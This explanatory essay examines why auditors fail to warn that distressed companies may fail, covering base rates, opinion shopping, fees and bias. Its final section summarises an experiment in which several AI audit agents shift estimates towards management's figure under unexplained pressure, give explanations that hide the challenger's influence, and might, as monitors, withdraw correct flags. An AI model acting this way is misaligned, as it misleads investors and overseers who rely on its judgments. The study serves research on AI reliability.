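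False warnings are far more common than missed ones. In *#Fail*, Condie and Moon (2025) examined 15,184 audit opinions on distressed American companies from 2010 to 2018. They defined failure broadly, including being forced off a stock exchange as well as bankruptcy. Even so, 81% to 91% of first warnings were false, depending on how pessimistic people were about the company on social media.

The main reason is that failure is rare even among distressed companies. Condie and Moon's figures imply that a little under 1% of the companies in their sample failed in the following year. In this research, a single year's loss is enough for a company to count as distressed.

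Suppose auditors examine 10,000 distressed companies, of which 100 will fail within a year. They issue warnings for 70 of the 100 that will fail and 396 (4%) of the 9,900 that will survive. This is good performance, but only 70 of their 466 warnings are followed by failure. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, better auditors make half as many errors of each kind. In the other, the original auditors examine a sample in which half the companies fail.

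| | Warned and failed | Failed with no warning | Warned and survived | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 companies, 100 fail | 70 | 30 | 396 | 85% |
| Same companies, better auditors | 85 | 15 | 198 | 70% |
| 200 companies, 100 fail | 70 | 30 | 4 | 5% |

Halving both kinds of error still leaves 70% of warnings false. Changing the sample makes the original auditors look almost perfect, although their skill and threshold are the same. Researchers often build samples with a higher share of bankruptcies than in practice, because a random sample would contain hardly any. The share of false warnings in such a sample can't be used to estimate the share in practice.

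The warnings are still useful to investors. In the first case, 15% of companies with a warning fail, compared with 0.3% of those without one.

Calling a warning false because the company didn't file for bankruptcy can also be unfair. Companies can stop operating normally without filing. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns Twenty Year Review* reports 1,785 warnings for 2018 and says that 310 of those companies filed no audit opinion for 2019 because they had gone private, gone out of business or stopped reporting. Others survive because someone keeps lending to them. ABI describes Bridgetech, which had no revenue and an accumulated deficit of $58 million but kept going through private financing. An auditor could reasonably doubt that such a company would last. Condie and Moon found that companies with a warning were more likely than others to raise money by issuing shares, so some may have survived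 by fixing the problem that worried the auditor.

The low failure rate after warnings also suggests that auditors generally don wait until they are nearly certain a company will fail. If they warned only when failure was more likely than not, more than half of the companies they warned about should fail. In Condie and Moon's sample, only about 9% to 19% of the companies with a first warning failed in the following year, and the borderline cases were presumably even less likely to fail. Warning at a 10% risk makes sense only if missing a failure is at least nine times as bad as giving a false warning. Some auditors may still hold back warnings about particular clients, which an average wouldn't show, and the public may want warnings at even lower risks.

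### Do statistical models do better?

To judge whether auditors could have foreseen more failures, researchers compare auditors' warnings with statistical models that estimate the risk of failure from information available at the time. If a model identifies many of the failures that auditors missed, with the same rate of false alarms, those failures were at least partly predictable.

Hian Chye Koh compared a model for predicting bankruptcy with auditors' warnings, using 165 American companies that went bankrupt between 1978 and 1985 and 165 matched companies that did not. The model identified 85% of the bankrupt companies, while the auditors had warned about 54%. Neither wrongly flagged any of the surviving companies.

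On its face, this is strong evidence that auditors could have warned more often without raising more false alarms. They may have recognised the danger in many of the other cases but set their threshold for warning too high, or they may have been worse than the model at recognising it. But real auditors warn many companies that survive, and none of the 165 survivors in this sample had received a warning, so the sample probably included few of the struggling survivors that make the job hard. The model also had information that no auditor has, because Koh tested it on each company after fitting it to the others, including companies that failed later.

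Koh also estimated overall accuracy, adjusted for how rare bankruptcy is, at 99.91% for the model and 99.73% for the auditors. These figures imply that about 0.6% of companies went bankrupt, so an auditor who never gave a warning would have been right about 99.4% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a useful auditor from one who never warns.

When researchers compare only distressed companies and adjust for the rarity of failure, auditors no longer look clearly worse than the models, and neither predicts bankruptcy very well. In 2007, Sun described the evidence as mixed in *A re-evaluation of auditors’ opinions versus statistical models in bankruptcy prediction*. Sun's own model added stock returns, market value and the failure rate in each company's industry, and it outperformed auditors on companies not used to build it. Auditors seemed to give too little weight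 to how many similar companies were failing, which is a weakness in assessing risk and can occur without any reluctance to report it.

Auditors also have information that the models lack. Gutiérrez Caro (2020), in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, used American data from 1996 to 2015 and found that warnings alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios. Adding the warnings to a fuller model, which used market data as well as ratios, brought a small improvement. The model predicted 4.4% more defaults, apparently without more false alarms.

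A warning is also less detailed than a model's estimate, because an auditor either warns or doesn't, while a model can rank every company from safest to riskiest. An auditor with a very good private ranking would lose most of that information by reducing it to yes or no. Equal predictive power is therefore a better result for auditors than it might seem.

### What social media users noticed

Condie and Moon looked for useful information outside the accounts. They collected posts about each company that were written in the 90 days before its audit opinion on Twitter and Stocktwits, a similar site for investors. A language model then rated how pessimistic the posts were about the company's shares.

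Companies with more pessimistic posts were more likely to fail in the following year, even after Condie and Moon controlled for stock-market estimates of default risk and how heavily investors were betting against the shares. But pessimism didn't reliably predict whether the auditor would warn, and controlling for the warnings barely weakened the link between pessimism and failure. The posts therefore contained information about failure that auditors' opinions mostly didn't reflect.

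This looks more like missing evidence than reluctance. Auditors in those years probably did not study social media, and some posts drew on users' own experience as customers or investors. Still, the study can't rule out that auditors knew the same facts from other sources and chose not to act.

The effect is also too small to explain many missed warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in pessimism (a fairly large difference between companies) raised the chance of failure by 0.06 percentage points, or about six more failures per 10,000 companies. A change that small wouldn't justify a warning on its own, although many small signals together might.

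Condie and Moon then divided the companies into three equal groups by how pessimistic the posts were. Auditors had given no warning in 59% of the failures in the most pessimistic group and 87% in the least pessimistic. We would expect this pattern if some collapses surprise nearly everyone, users and auditors alike.

These rates are much higher than the 30% that Rickling and colleagues found, partly because Condie and Moon concentrated on first warnings. Repeating last year's warning is easier than giving a new one. Among the 305 bankrupt companies, about 45% of those with a warning had also received one the year before, compared with 6% of those without a warning. Excluding the companies with an earlier warning would raise the share of missed warnings from 30% to about 42%. The broader definition of failure probably matters too, since an exchange can remove a company for a low share price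 while it still has enough money to continue.

### Do the misses show reluctance?

In the data from Rickling and colleagues, companies that failed without a warning looked much healthier than those that got one. If auditors often recognised a hopeless company and kept quiet, many of the companies that got no warning should have looked just as bad as those that did.

| Average for bankrupt companies | With a warning | Without a warning |
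|---|---|---|
| In default on a debt | 34% | 4% |
| Estimated bankruptcy risk (score) | 49 | 9 |
| Days from audit report to bankruptcy | 162 | 232 |

*An analysis of Chapter 11 and Chapter 7 bankruptcy filings* supports the same conclusion. It covers public companies that went bankrupt from 2008 to 2012. Those filing under Chapter 7, which generally means closing down and selling the assets, were more distressed and more likely to have received a warning than those filing under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise and continue. A company may use Chapter 11 to renegotiate its debts while its business is still sound, so an auditor could reasonably have failed to foresee the filing.

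Some apparent misses fall outside the auditor's job. The American standard requires auditors to assess survival for up to one year from the date of the accounts, but Rickling and colleagues counted bankruptcies up to one year from the audit report. In their sample, companies without a warning received the report, on average, about 80 days after the end of the financial year and went bankrupt 232 days later. That is 312 days in total, so some of them probably failed after the year the auditor had to assess. Even within that year, "substantial doubt" is a judgment about the evidence at the time of the audit, not a forecast. *There's No Place Like Home* points out that nobody has established what share of bankruptcies a good auditor should warn about, so a rate of 50% is not in itself a sign of failure.

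Healthier-looking accounts don't completely clear auditors of blame. The comparison covers only what researchers can measure from outside, so it misses things the auditor may have known, such as the loss of a customer or a bank's plan to refuse a loan. The accounts may also look healthy because the auditor allowed flattering figures. And because the comparison uses averages, it can't rule out a minority of cases in which the auditor saw serious trouble and gave no warning. Researchers who study auditors' motives look for those cases.

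The best evidence here that auditors' threshold for warning itself changed comes from the financial crisis. After Rickling and colleagues controlled for size, default, earlier warnings and estimated bankruptcy risk, auditors were still more likely to warn during the crisis, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. By 2012–2014 they were clearly less likely to warn than during the crisis. Rickling and colleagues attribute this to auditors being more cautious when their profession is under scrutiny.

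But a company with the same accounts can be more likely to fail in a crisis. A company that needs to refinance a loan is in more danger when banks have stopped lending, so an auditor whose threshold for warning stays the same should warn more often in a crisis and less often when credit returns. Scarce credit should also have endangered the small clients of small audit firms, yet Rickling and colleagues found a clear change only at the Big Four, which favours their explanation. However, *The Global Financial Crisis* found that both large and small audit firms became more likely to warn once the crisis began.

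## Why do auditors who see trouble hold back the warning?

Many companies that fail without a warning looked fairly healthy from outside, but in some cases the auditor probably saw serious trouble and kept quiet. An auditor who gives a warning can lose the client, and the warning may help bring about the failure it predicts. But keeping quiet also carries risks, mainly lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Researchers have fairly good evidence that clients leave auditors who warn about them, and much weaker evidence that consulting fees keep auditors quiet.

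### Losing the client

An auditor usually discusses a going-concern warning with the client before issuing it. The client may argue that its rescue plans make the warning unnecessary, or that the warning would deepen its troubles. If the auditor isn't persuaded, the client can look for another auditor who is less likely to warn, a practice called opinion shopping.

In *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, which records the auditor's reservation about the accounts. But the companies that switched did not systematically choose audit firms that gave fewer qualified opinions, and limited evidence suggested that they did not get cleaner opinions afterwards. Later American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first and concluded that opinion shopping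 was futile.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued that comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they switch auditors is misleading. Suppose 100 companies received clean opinions last year and have since run into trouble. Their current auditors would warn about 70 of them, while new auditors would warn about 40. If all 100 switch, they go from no warnings to 40, so switching appears to have made their opinions worse even though it prevented 30 warnings.

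To detect opinion shopping, a study should compare the opinion each company received with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Nobody can observe that hypothetical opinion, so Lennox estimated it from companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed. In American data from 1996 to 1998, companies tended to dismiss their auditors when a new one was less likely to give an unfavourable opinion. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of dismissals, and had earlier found the same behaviour in Britain. The 17% estimate depends on how well the statistical model predicts the hypothetical opinions.

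Other details fit the explanation. Dismissals that looked like opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. Companies may have waited to see what their auditor would conclude, needed time to find a more compliant one, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to uncover problems. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, were also more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave, though Lennox could not tell whether they resigned in protest or managers removed them.

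Companies can also shop for a favorable opinion without changing audit firms. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that American companies avoided warnings by moving to a different office of the same firm. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues) found that Chinese companies did so by influencing which partner the firm put in charge of the audit. However, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies succeeded by changing firms but not by changing partners.

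Another study, summarised by the American Accounting Association, estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample had shopped for opinions. Of these, 16% received a going-concern warning, compared with 28% of the rest. The 57% doesn't conflict with Lennox's 17%, which is a share of dismissals rather than companies.

None of this proves that any auditor held back. If audit firms differ in how readily they warn, companies can avoid warnings by choosing a firm that warns less readily, even when every auditor reports what it believes. But auditors know that clients can leave, which gives them a reason to hold back.

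In *Costs Associated With Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions*, Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) measured what a warning costs the auditor by comparing Australian companies that received their first warning between 1994 and 1997 with similarly distressed companies that received clean opinions. The companies with warnings were more likely to change auditors, and their auditors lost proportionately more fees because clients left or failed. The lost fees are not purely a punishment for warning, because an auditor loses a failed client's fees whether or not it gave a warning.

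*There's No Place Like Home* raises the related objection that a failing client has few future fees to offer, so the auditor gains little by protecting it. This is a good argument when failure is almost certain. But most companies that receive a warning survive the following year, so an auditor with a troubled client can usually expect more fees. The temptation to keep quiet should be greatest when the company is in danger but will probably survive. In the earlier threshold formula, lost fees therefore add mostly to C_false, the cost of a false alarm, and less to *d*, the cost of a correct warning.

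### Do consulting fees buy silence?

Audit firms also sell their clients other services, such as tax advice and consulting. Regulators worry that an auditor who earns a lot from these services has more to lose by upsetting the client. Audit firms reply that the extra work teaches them about the client's business and improves the audit. Both could be right, because the fees might make the auditor less willing to warn while the knowledge makes it better at detecting trouble.

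In an American study, *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how readily auditors gave going-concern warnings and their consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* also found no significant link, among 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013.

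Other researchers have found a link between consulting fees and warnings. In *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange review studies from several countries and describe the evidence as mixed. In the United States, Blay and Geiger (2013) found that higher consulting fees went with fewer warnings in 2004–2006. In Britain, Basioudis and colleagues (2008) found the same pattern, but Wu and colleagues (2016) found no overall link once they accounted for differences in companies' audit committees.

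The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Several early ones counted every kind of auditor reservation, including disputes over accounting methods, so they are weak evidence about going-concern warnings in particular. Others included healthy companies, which almost never receive a warning however much consulting they buy. Adding thousands of these companies to a sample makes any effect on troubled companies harder to detect.

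Studies limited to bankrupt companies avoid that problem but have small samples. Suppose high consulting fees reduce the share of failing companies that receive a warning from 55% to 45%, which would be a serious effect. A simple comparison of 100 companies with high fees and 100 with low fees would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* similarly suggests that studies may have found no link because their measures of audit quality lack statistical power.

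The period studied also seems to matter, but two papers disagree about whether the problem grew or faded after 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to tighten financial reporting and auditing. Blay and Geiger attributed their result to their later data, since studies of American fees for 2000 had found no link. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non-audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher consulting fees reduced warnings around 2002, but they read the later trends as a sign that audits had improved.

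Geiger and colleagues tried to avoid several of these weaknesses in their own study of 1,791 Australian company reports from 2004 to 2013. They counted only first-time going-concern warnings. The 694 companies without a warning had all made a loss and owed more in the short term than they had in short-term assets. Auditors with higher consulting fees gave fewer warnings, as regulators feared, but their opinions were more accurate, with fewer false warnings and fewer missed ones.

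The drop in false warnings is not very informative, because 61% of the companies that survived had received a warning, so almost any reduction in warnings would cut the number of false ones. But missed warnings also fell, which better knowledge of the client could explain and a higher threshold for issuing warnings could not. This supports the audit firms' argument, but the evidence is thin because only 97 of the companies failed, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in ways that make their survival easier to judge.

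If consulting fees discourage warnings, the effect is too small or inconsistent to appear in most studies. Fees for the audit itself don't explain silence any better. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found that American manufacturers that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning. The fees probably didn't cause the warnings, because auditing a company in trouble takes more work and so leads to higher fees.

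### Lawsuits and reputation

DeFond and colleagues suggest they found no link because auditors have more to lose by compromising than they gain in fees. When a company collapses without a warning, its investors may sue the auditor, and other clients may doubt the value of the auditor's approval. In the threshold formula, both risks raise C_miss, the cost of a miss, which lowers the threshold for warning.

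*There's No Place Like Home* cites Kaplan and Williams (2013) for the finding that auditors can protect themselves from litigation by giving warnings. Investors who have read a warning will find it harder to argue that nobody told them about the danger. If auditors expect this protection, fear of lawsuits should make them warn more often. It may even make them warn too often, since a warning protects the auditor whether or not it tells investors anything useful.

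Lawsuits can't fully offset the fear of losing a client. An auditor who warns about a troubled company faces an unhappy client straight away, while one who stays quiet will usually escape a lawsuit because the company will probably survive. A large but unlikely penalty may still outweigh a small and likely one, especially when courts and regulators are paying attention. Rickling and colleagues explained the extra warnings during the financial crisis in much the same way.

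### Fear of causing the failure

A warning can make a company's position worse. Lenders may cancel its credit or charge more, and customers may move to competitors that seem safer. So an auditor may hold back a justified warning for fear of causing the failure of a company that could have survived.

Companies with warnings fail more often. In *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues assembled 20,773 yearly records of American companies from 2000 to 2014. About 18% of companies with a warning filed for bankruptcy in the following year, compared with 1.2% of those without one. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* compared companies with a warning to other distressed companies, found a similar difference, and treated it as confirmation that warnings cause failures.

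But we would see the same difference if warnings had no effect and auditors used their private information to spot companies that would fail. *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) also addresses how to separate these two explanations. Three of its four authors later worked on the Papakostas study, which estimated the effect of warnings under different assumptions about how much auditors privately know.

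| Assumption about auditors' private knowledge | Average increase in the chance of bankruptcy caused by a warning |
|---|---|
| They know little beyond public data | 10 percentage points |
| They know a moderate amount | 4.1 points |
| They know a lot | 0.7 points |
| They know a lot, and most of it is bad news | 0.3 points |

The more the auditor knows, the more of the difference its foresight can explain, and the less the warning can have caused. Researchers can't observe what auditors know privately, so no data can show which assumption about that knowledge is right. For Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, a warning in 2009 would have raised the chance of bankruptcy from about 3% to 11% under one assumption and from 4% to 6% under another.

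The model also rules out the possibility that a warning helps a company. This assumption, which Papakostas and colleagues call uncontroversial, is questionable because a warning might push managers to cut costs sooner or raise money, as many of the companies in Condie and Moon's study did. A method that allows only harmful effects or none could exaggerate the average harm.

Two other studies found little sign of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Carey and colleagues found no evidence that a warning made the Australian companies they studied more likely to fail. Bosman, in *Accountability under pressure*, studied audits in the Netherlands, where the law requires many private companies to be audited. About 92% of organisations that received a warning for the years 2012 to 2018 did not go bankrupt within 36 months of the date of the accounts. Bosman concludes that people have probably overstated the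 danger.

In the Dutch figures, bankruptcy followed 8% of warnings, so warnings can't have caused it in more than that share of cases. But they may still raise the risk. Only about 0.3% of Dutch statutory audits in the study preceded a bankruptcy, so a warning could multiply a company's risk several times and most companies that received one would still survive. A warning might also force a company into a sale or restructuring that never appears in bankruptcy records.

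### Would this fear make auditors warn less?

Auditors can be more willing to warn that a company may fail when the warning itself makes failure more likely. *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* includes a model of an auditor who cares only about whether the opinion turns out to be right. Such an auditor has less to fear from a self-fulfilling warning because it is less likely to prove false.

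The earlier threshold formula shows how this works. Let *p* now be the chance that the company fails without a warning, and let δ be the amount by which a warning raises it. The auditor warns when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p* − δ) × C_false,

which gives a threshold of

C_false × (1 − δ) / (C_false + C_miss).

For the reporter in the earlier example, with losses of 20 and 30, a warning that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of failure lowers the threshold from 60% to 54%.

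Most auditors presumably care about more than being right. They may feel responsible for jobs lost because of their warning, or they may lose fees when the client fails. Let K be the auditor's loss from each failure that the warning causes. The threshold becomes

[C_false + δ × (K − C_false)] / (C_false + C_miss).

With K at 80, the threshold rises to 70%. Fear of causing a bankruptcy discourages warnings only if the auditor considers causing one worse than giving a false warning (K > C_false).

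An experiment suggests that the discouraging effect can be the stronger one. Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, had people play a game as auditors and clients. The auditor told the client how likely the business was to survive and whether a warning was coming, and the client could then switch auditors to avoid it. When warnings were self-fulfilling, auditors gave fewer of them and clients switched more often, especially when the audit evidence predicted survival poorly.

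In this game, the fear of causing a failure was hard to separate from the fear of losing the client, because a warning that can destroy a company gives its managers a much stronger reason to change auditors. An auditor who feels no concern for the company therefore still has more to lose by giving such a warning. The model behind the experiment also predicted that auditors with less accurate evidence would give more clean opinions. They didn't, but clients changed auditors more often.

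Whether real auditors behave this way depends on what they believe about warnings, which may be wrong. An auditor who thinks warnings destroy companies may hold back even if warnings have almost no effect on whether companies survive. Nobody has measured how many missed warnings result from this belief.

### Warnings given in private

Some auditors warn the client's managers but not the public. According to the insolvency report on Mexx, a Dutch clothing company, Deloitte privately warned Mexx's managers on 30 June 2014 that the company might not survive. Mexx then filed unaudited accounts for 2013, and went bankrupt more than eight months after the warning. Deloitte's opinion on older accounts had contained a warning, but readers had no up-to-date opinion to rely on.

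Bosman found that of 572 bankrupt Dutch organisations that required an audit, only about 11% had filed an audit opinion for the year before bankruptcy. Of the 62 opinions on file, 39 contained no going-concern warning. Where no opinion was filed, the auditor may have been reluctant, still collecting evidence, or unable to finish because the company stopped cooperating. Partner Logistics, for example, stated in draft accounts filed in January 2012 that its auditor was still considering what to write about the company's survival. The company went bankrupt that June.

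In cases like these, the auditor recognised the danger, but the delay or the missing filing kept the warning from the public. Since 2023, Dutch auditors have had to tell a company's works council, which represents its employees, when an audit opinion warns that the company may not survive. The rule applies only after the auditor has issued the opinion, so it would not have helped Mexx's staff.

### Reading the evidence the client's way

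Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that incentives distort an auditor's private judgment as well as the decision to report it. They think most bad audits come from honest people who unconsciously interpret unclear evidence in the client's favour, not from auditors who knowingly hide problems. This bias is easy to act on in accounting because many judgments have no single right answer. Upsetting a client also has immediate consequences, while the harm from a missed problem is distant and uncertain.

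In one experiment, participants read the same information about a company for sale and estimated its value. Those acting as the seller's auditor gave higher estimates than those acting as the buyer's auditor, even though the researchers paid them for coming close to the judgment of impartial experts. In another, professional auditors judging several unclear accounting cases were more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them.

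If participants had been knowingly favouring the client, paying them for accuracy should have reduced the difference. It persisted, which is good evidence that the bias was sincere, though only in an artificial setting where participants had no colleagues checking their work and no lawsuits or career damage to fear. In *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, King (2002) found that the bias disappeared when people playing auditors belonged to groups that pressured them to follow shared norms. Audit firms are such groups, although their norms could also favour keeping clients happy.

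These experiments did not involve going-concern warnings, but one by Blay (2005) did. *There's No Place Like Home* cites it as evidence of bias in such decisions. Experienced auditors assessed a company whose survival was in doubt. Those who risked losing the client read the information as more favourable to the company's survival, and were more likely to suggest a report with no warning. Those who faced a high risk of litigation read it as less favourable, and were more likely to suggest a warning. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore offset an auditor's reluctance to warn and also bias the auditor towards reading the evidence as unfavourable.

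Other influences can make auditors too pessimistic. In an experiment by Joe (2003), negative press coverage made auditors more likely to warn even though it contained no new information. Joe concluded that the auditors had given too much weight to repeated bad news, and had not become more worried about being sued.

Blay, Moon and Paterson found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *There's No Place Like Home*, which examined 22,862 audit reports on distressed American companies from 2001 to 2011, all by firms outside the Big Four. Auditors were more likely to give a first warning if other auditors in their state had given warnings at a high rate the year before. A one-standard-deviation increase in the state's rate raised the likelihood of a warning by nearly 6%, even after the researchers controlled for the local economy and legal climate.

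The additional warnings did not make the auditors more accurate. False warnings became more common, but missed warnings did not become rarer, and in some analyses they increased. If nearby warnings had only lowered the auditors' threshold for issuing one, the auditors should have caught at least a few more failures. The researchers think the auditors gave too much weight to examples that came easily to mind, but they can't rule out an economic explanation. The results also show why counting warnings is a poor way to measure an auditor's independence.

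### Extra checks that find nothing

Managers at an audit firm can discourage staff from looking for trouble. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked supervisors to rate an auditor who had spent extra time investigating something suspicious. The supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation found no error in the accounts, even though the decision to investigate was just as sensible. Psychologists call it the outcome effect when people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time.

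The penalty matters because most extra checks find nothing. If one check in ten finds a problem, an auditor who always investigates will disappoint the supervisor nine times for each success. A junior auditor can avoid this by accepting the client's explanation and finishing on time. If the client's accounts contain a serious error, it may go unnoticed for years, and by then the auditor may have moved to another job.

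The experiments concerned checks on the accounts, not going-concern warnings, which more senior auditors are responsible for. The link to missed warnings is therefore indirect. A junior who doesn't ask about an odd transaction may leave the partner who signs the report without the evidence to justify a warning.

### A higher threshold or a distorted reading?

Fear of losing clients, dependence on their fees, and fear of causing a company to fail can raise the level of danger at which an auditor issues a warning. An auditor influenced only by these pressures still knows how much danger the company is in and could give an honest estimate in confidence. Fear of lawsuits and reputational damage lowers the threshold for warning. Unconscious bias changes the auditor's estimate, so the auditor sincerely believes the company is safer than the evidence suggests. The outcome effect acts before the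 auditor makes an estimate or decides whether to warn, because it reduces the evidence that auditors collect.

Blay's experiment shows that fear of losing a client can affect an auditor's judgment in more than one way. The auditor may demand stronger evidence before warning, and may also interpret the existing evidence too favorably. Researchers can seldom distinguish these effects using records of past audits, because the records contain the auditor's opinion but not how likely the auditor thought trouble was.

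Suppose a company has a 30% chance of failing. One auditor estimates this correctly but warns only above 40%. Another warns above 25% but has convinced itself that the chance is only 20%. Both give a clean report. If the second auditor is equally optimistic about every client, its false and missed warnings could look just like those of an auditor with a high threshold. Only their private estimates would distinguish the two. Harsher penalties for silence could persuade the first auditor to warn, but they would help less with the second, who doesn't know there is anything to report.

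## Do the pressures that move auditors also move AI agents?

Auditors also face pressure from inside their own firms. Lord and DeZoort (2001), in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses*, tested whether this pressure could get auditors to sign off a materially misstated balance, one wrong by enough to matter to investors. According to the summary in Wang (2026), *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, an instruction from a superior made the auditors more willing to sign, while pressure from peers had no significant effect. Wang then ran a similar test on AI agents. Most of them also yielded somewhat to a superior, but the strongest models ignored the client's attempts to get a more lenient answer, and hints of a personal reward made the agents harder to sway.

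### How human auditors respond

Later experiments found similar effects of pressure from superiors but differed on pressure from peers. Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand (2017), in *The impact of social influence pressures, commitment, and personality on judgments*, found the same pattern among auditors in Japan. Nasution and Östermark (2012), in *The impact of social pressures, locus of control, and professional commitment*, reused Lord and DeZoort's case in Indonesia and found that pressure from peers changed auditors' judgments as well. They cite Indonesia's respect for hierarchy and the group as an explanation, though people often describe Japan the same way.

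Clients can also influence auditors. In *Essays on Auditor Independence* (Nasution, 2013), auditors were more likely to compromise their independence in a dispute if the client threatened to replace them. But Wang cites a 2017 experiment by Koch and Salterio in which excessive client pressure led some auditors to propose larger corrections to the accounts.

### A challenge with no new evidence

Wang gave language models the role of a senior associate, an auditor below the rank of manager, checking a fictional manufacturer's accounts. Each of six cases concerned an amount the company had set aside for expected losses from unpaid bills, obsolete stock or warranty claims. Setting aside too little makes profits look better. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, but the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million.

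The agent first gave its own estimate. It then received a message that somebody considered the estimate too high or too low. The message asked it to reconsider but gave no further information. A "too high" message pushed the agent towards management's flattering figure, and a "too low" message pushed it away from that figure.

The challenger was the engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge), a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Some messages from the partner and the CFO included an inducement. The partner mentioned that the agent was the front runner for promotion, and the CFO mentioned that the company would soon be hiring and had been impressed by the agent's work. Other messages contained irrelevant details of similar length instead. A neutral message contained only a request to confirm or revise the answer.

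Wang tested twelve combinations of model and amount of reasoning, and analysed 9,050 responses to the follow-up messages. The scale for the estimates runs from 0 (management's figure) to 100 (the middle of the audit team's expected range). In the unpaid-bills case, a drop from 100 to 50 would cut the estimate from $1.95 million to $1.4 million.

The agents' first answers were reasonable. When they had only management's explanation, their average estimates stayed between 83 and 100. When management also supplied three supporting documents, the averages fell by 9 to 70 points, depending on the setting. The agents could distinguish evidence from assertion, which makes it more striking that many of them later changed their estimates without any evidence.

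### Who moved the agents, and in which direction?

The partner's challenge shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings, compared with the neutral message. The colleague and the outside reviewer each shifted it in seven. After Wang corrected for the number of tests, the colleague's effect held up in only three. The table shows the average change in points for some of the settings.

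| Agent | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | CFO says "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | +16 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | −52 | +39 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | −41 | +33 | −6 |

When the CFO called the estimate too high but offered no inducement, the GPT-6 models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it in 252 trials. Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of its trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

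The agents' response seems to depend on whether the challenger has a stake in the result. They might instead have ignored the CFO because they were deferring to members of their own firm, so Wang tested this by adding the outside reviewer, who belonged to another firm and had nothing to gain from either answer. The reviewer moved the agents at least as much as their own colleague did.

When challenged, the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved their estimates almost entirely towards caution. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI agents leaned towards reassurance in general, because they would then have yielded most readily when the challenge pointed towards management's figure. Their revised estimates mostly returned to the audit team's original expectation, often by dropping a concession they had made to management's documents. Wang's cases have no correct answer, so the experiment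 can't show whether the revisions made the estimates more accurate.

The other models moved in both directions. Sonnet 5.5 ignored the CFO completely, but changed its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called it too high. In a monitoring system, the partner's closest counterpart is the engineer or human reviewer who can dismiss a flag. A monitor that behaved like Sonnet 5.5 might resist pressure from the monitored agent but still withdraw a correct flag because its operator disagreed.

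This would be hard to spot from the written record. Agents that revised their estimates usually worked out the new figure from the case materials again, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the challenger, so a later reader would see what looked like an independent judgment.

### Why the inducements backfired

The offers of promotion and employment never made the agents yield more. Compared with the irrelevant details, the offers reduced how far the agents moved in the direction of the challenge by an average of 5.8 points. They also raised the share of cases that the agents escalated to a more senior auditor by 41 percentage points, and the share of explanations that named a threat to independence by 59 points.

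Agents may have held firmer partly because both inducements praised them. In an early version of the experiment, the partner's message, which was meant to be irrelevant, said that the agent's working papers were in good order, and this alone made agents yield less. Compared with that message, the inducements clearly reduced yielding in only four settings. The increase in escalation is easier to attribute to the inducements, because nearly all the agents' explanations mentioned them.

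The agents may also have been following auditing rules they had learned, rather than being hard to tempt in general. Opus 5.5 named the CFO's job hint as a threat to independence in every trial, but never named the partner's promotion hint as one. The profession's ethics code likewise lists employment with a client as a threat, but not promotion within the audit firm. AI monitoring has no comparable code that models could have learned from decades of textbooks, so a monitor might be less likely to notice an improper offer.

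Their resistance to the client also has limits, since an agent that ignores an interested party's unexplained objection may still accept a plausible story from that party. The CFO gave no reasons, but when a reply in Krishnan's experiment argued the case, the AI auditors sometimes reversed themselves. Wang cites a 2026 study by Balakavi in which an AI agent assessing sales leads believed a self-interested sales representative over the written records in nearly every case where they conflicted.

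Wang did not give human auditors the same test, so the differences between people and models come from comparing separate experiments. Each agent also faced only one challenge, while a real client can keep arguing for weeks.

### Could training take the place of incentives?

People have obvious reasons to obey a superior, such as wanting approval and a career. Training can give a model habits that have similar effects.

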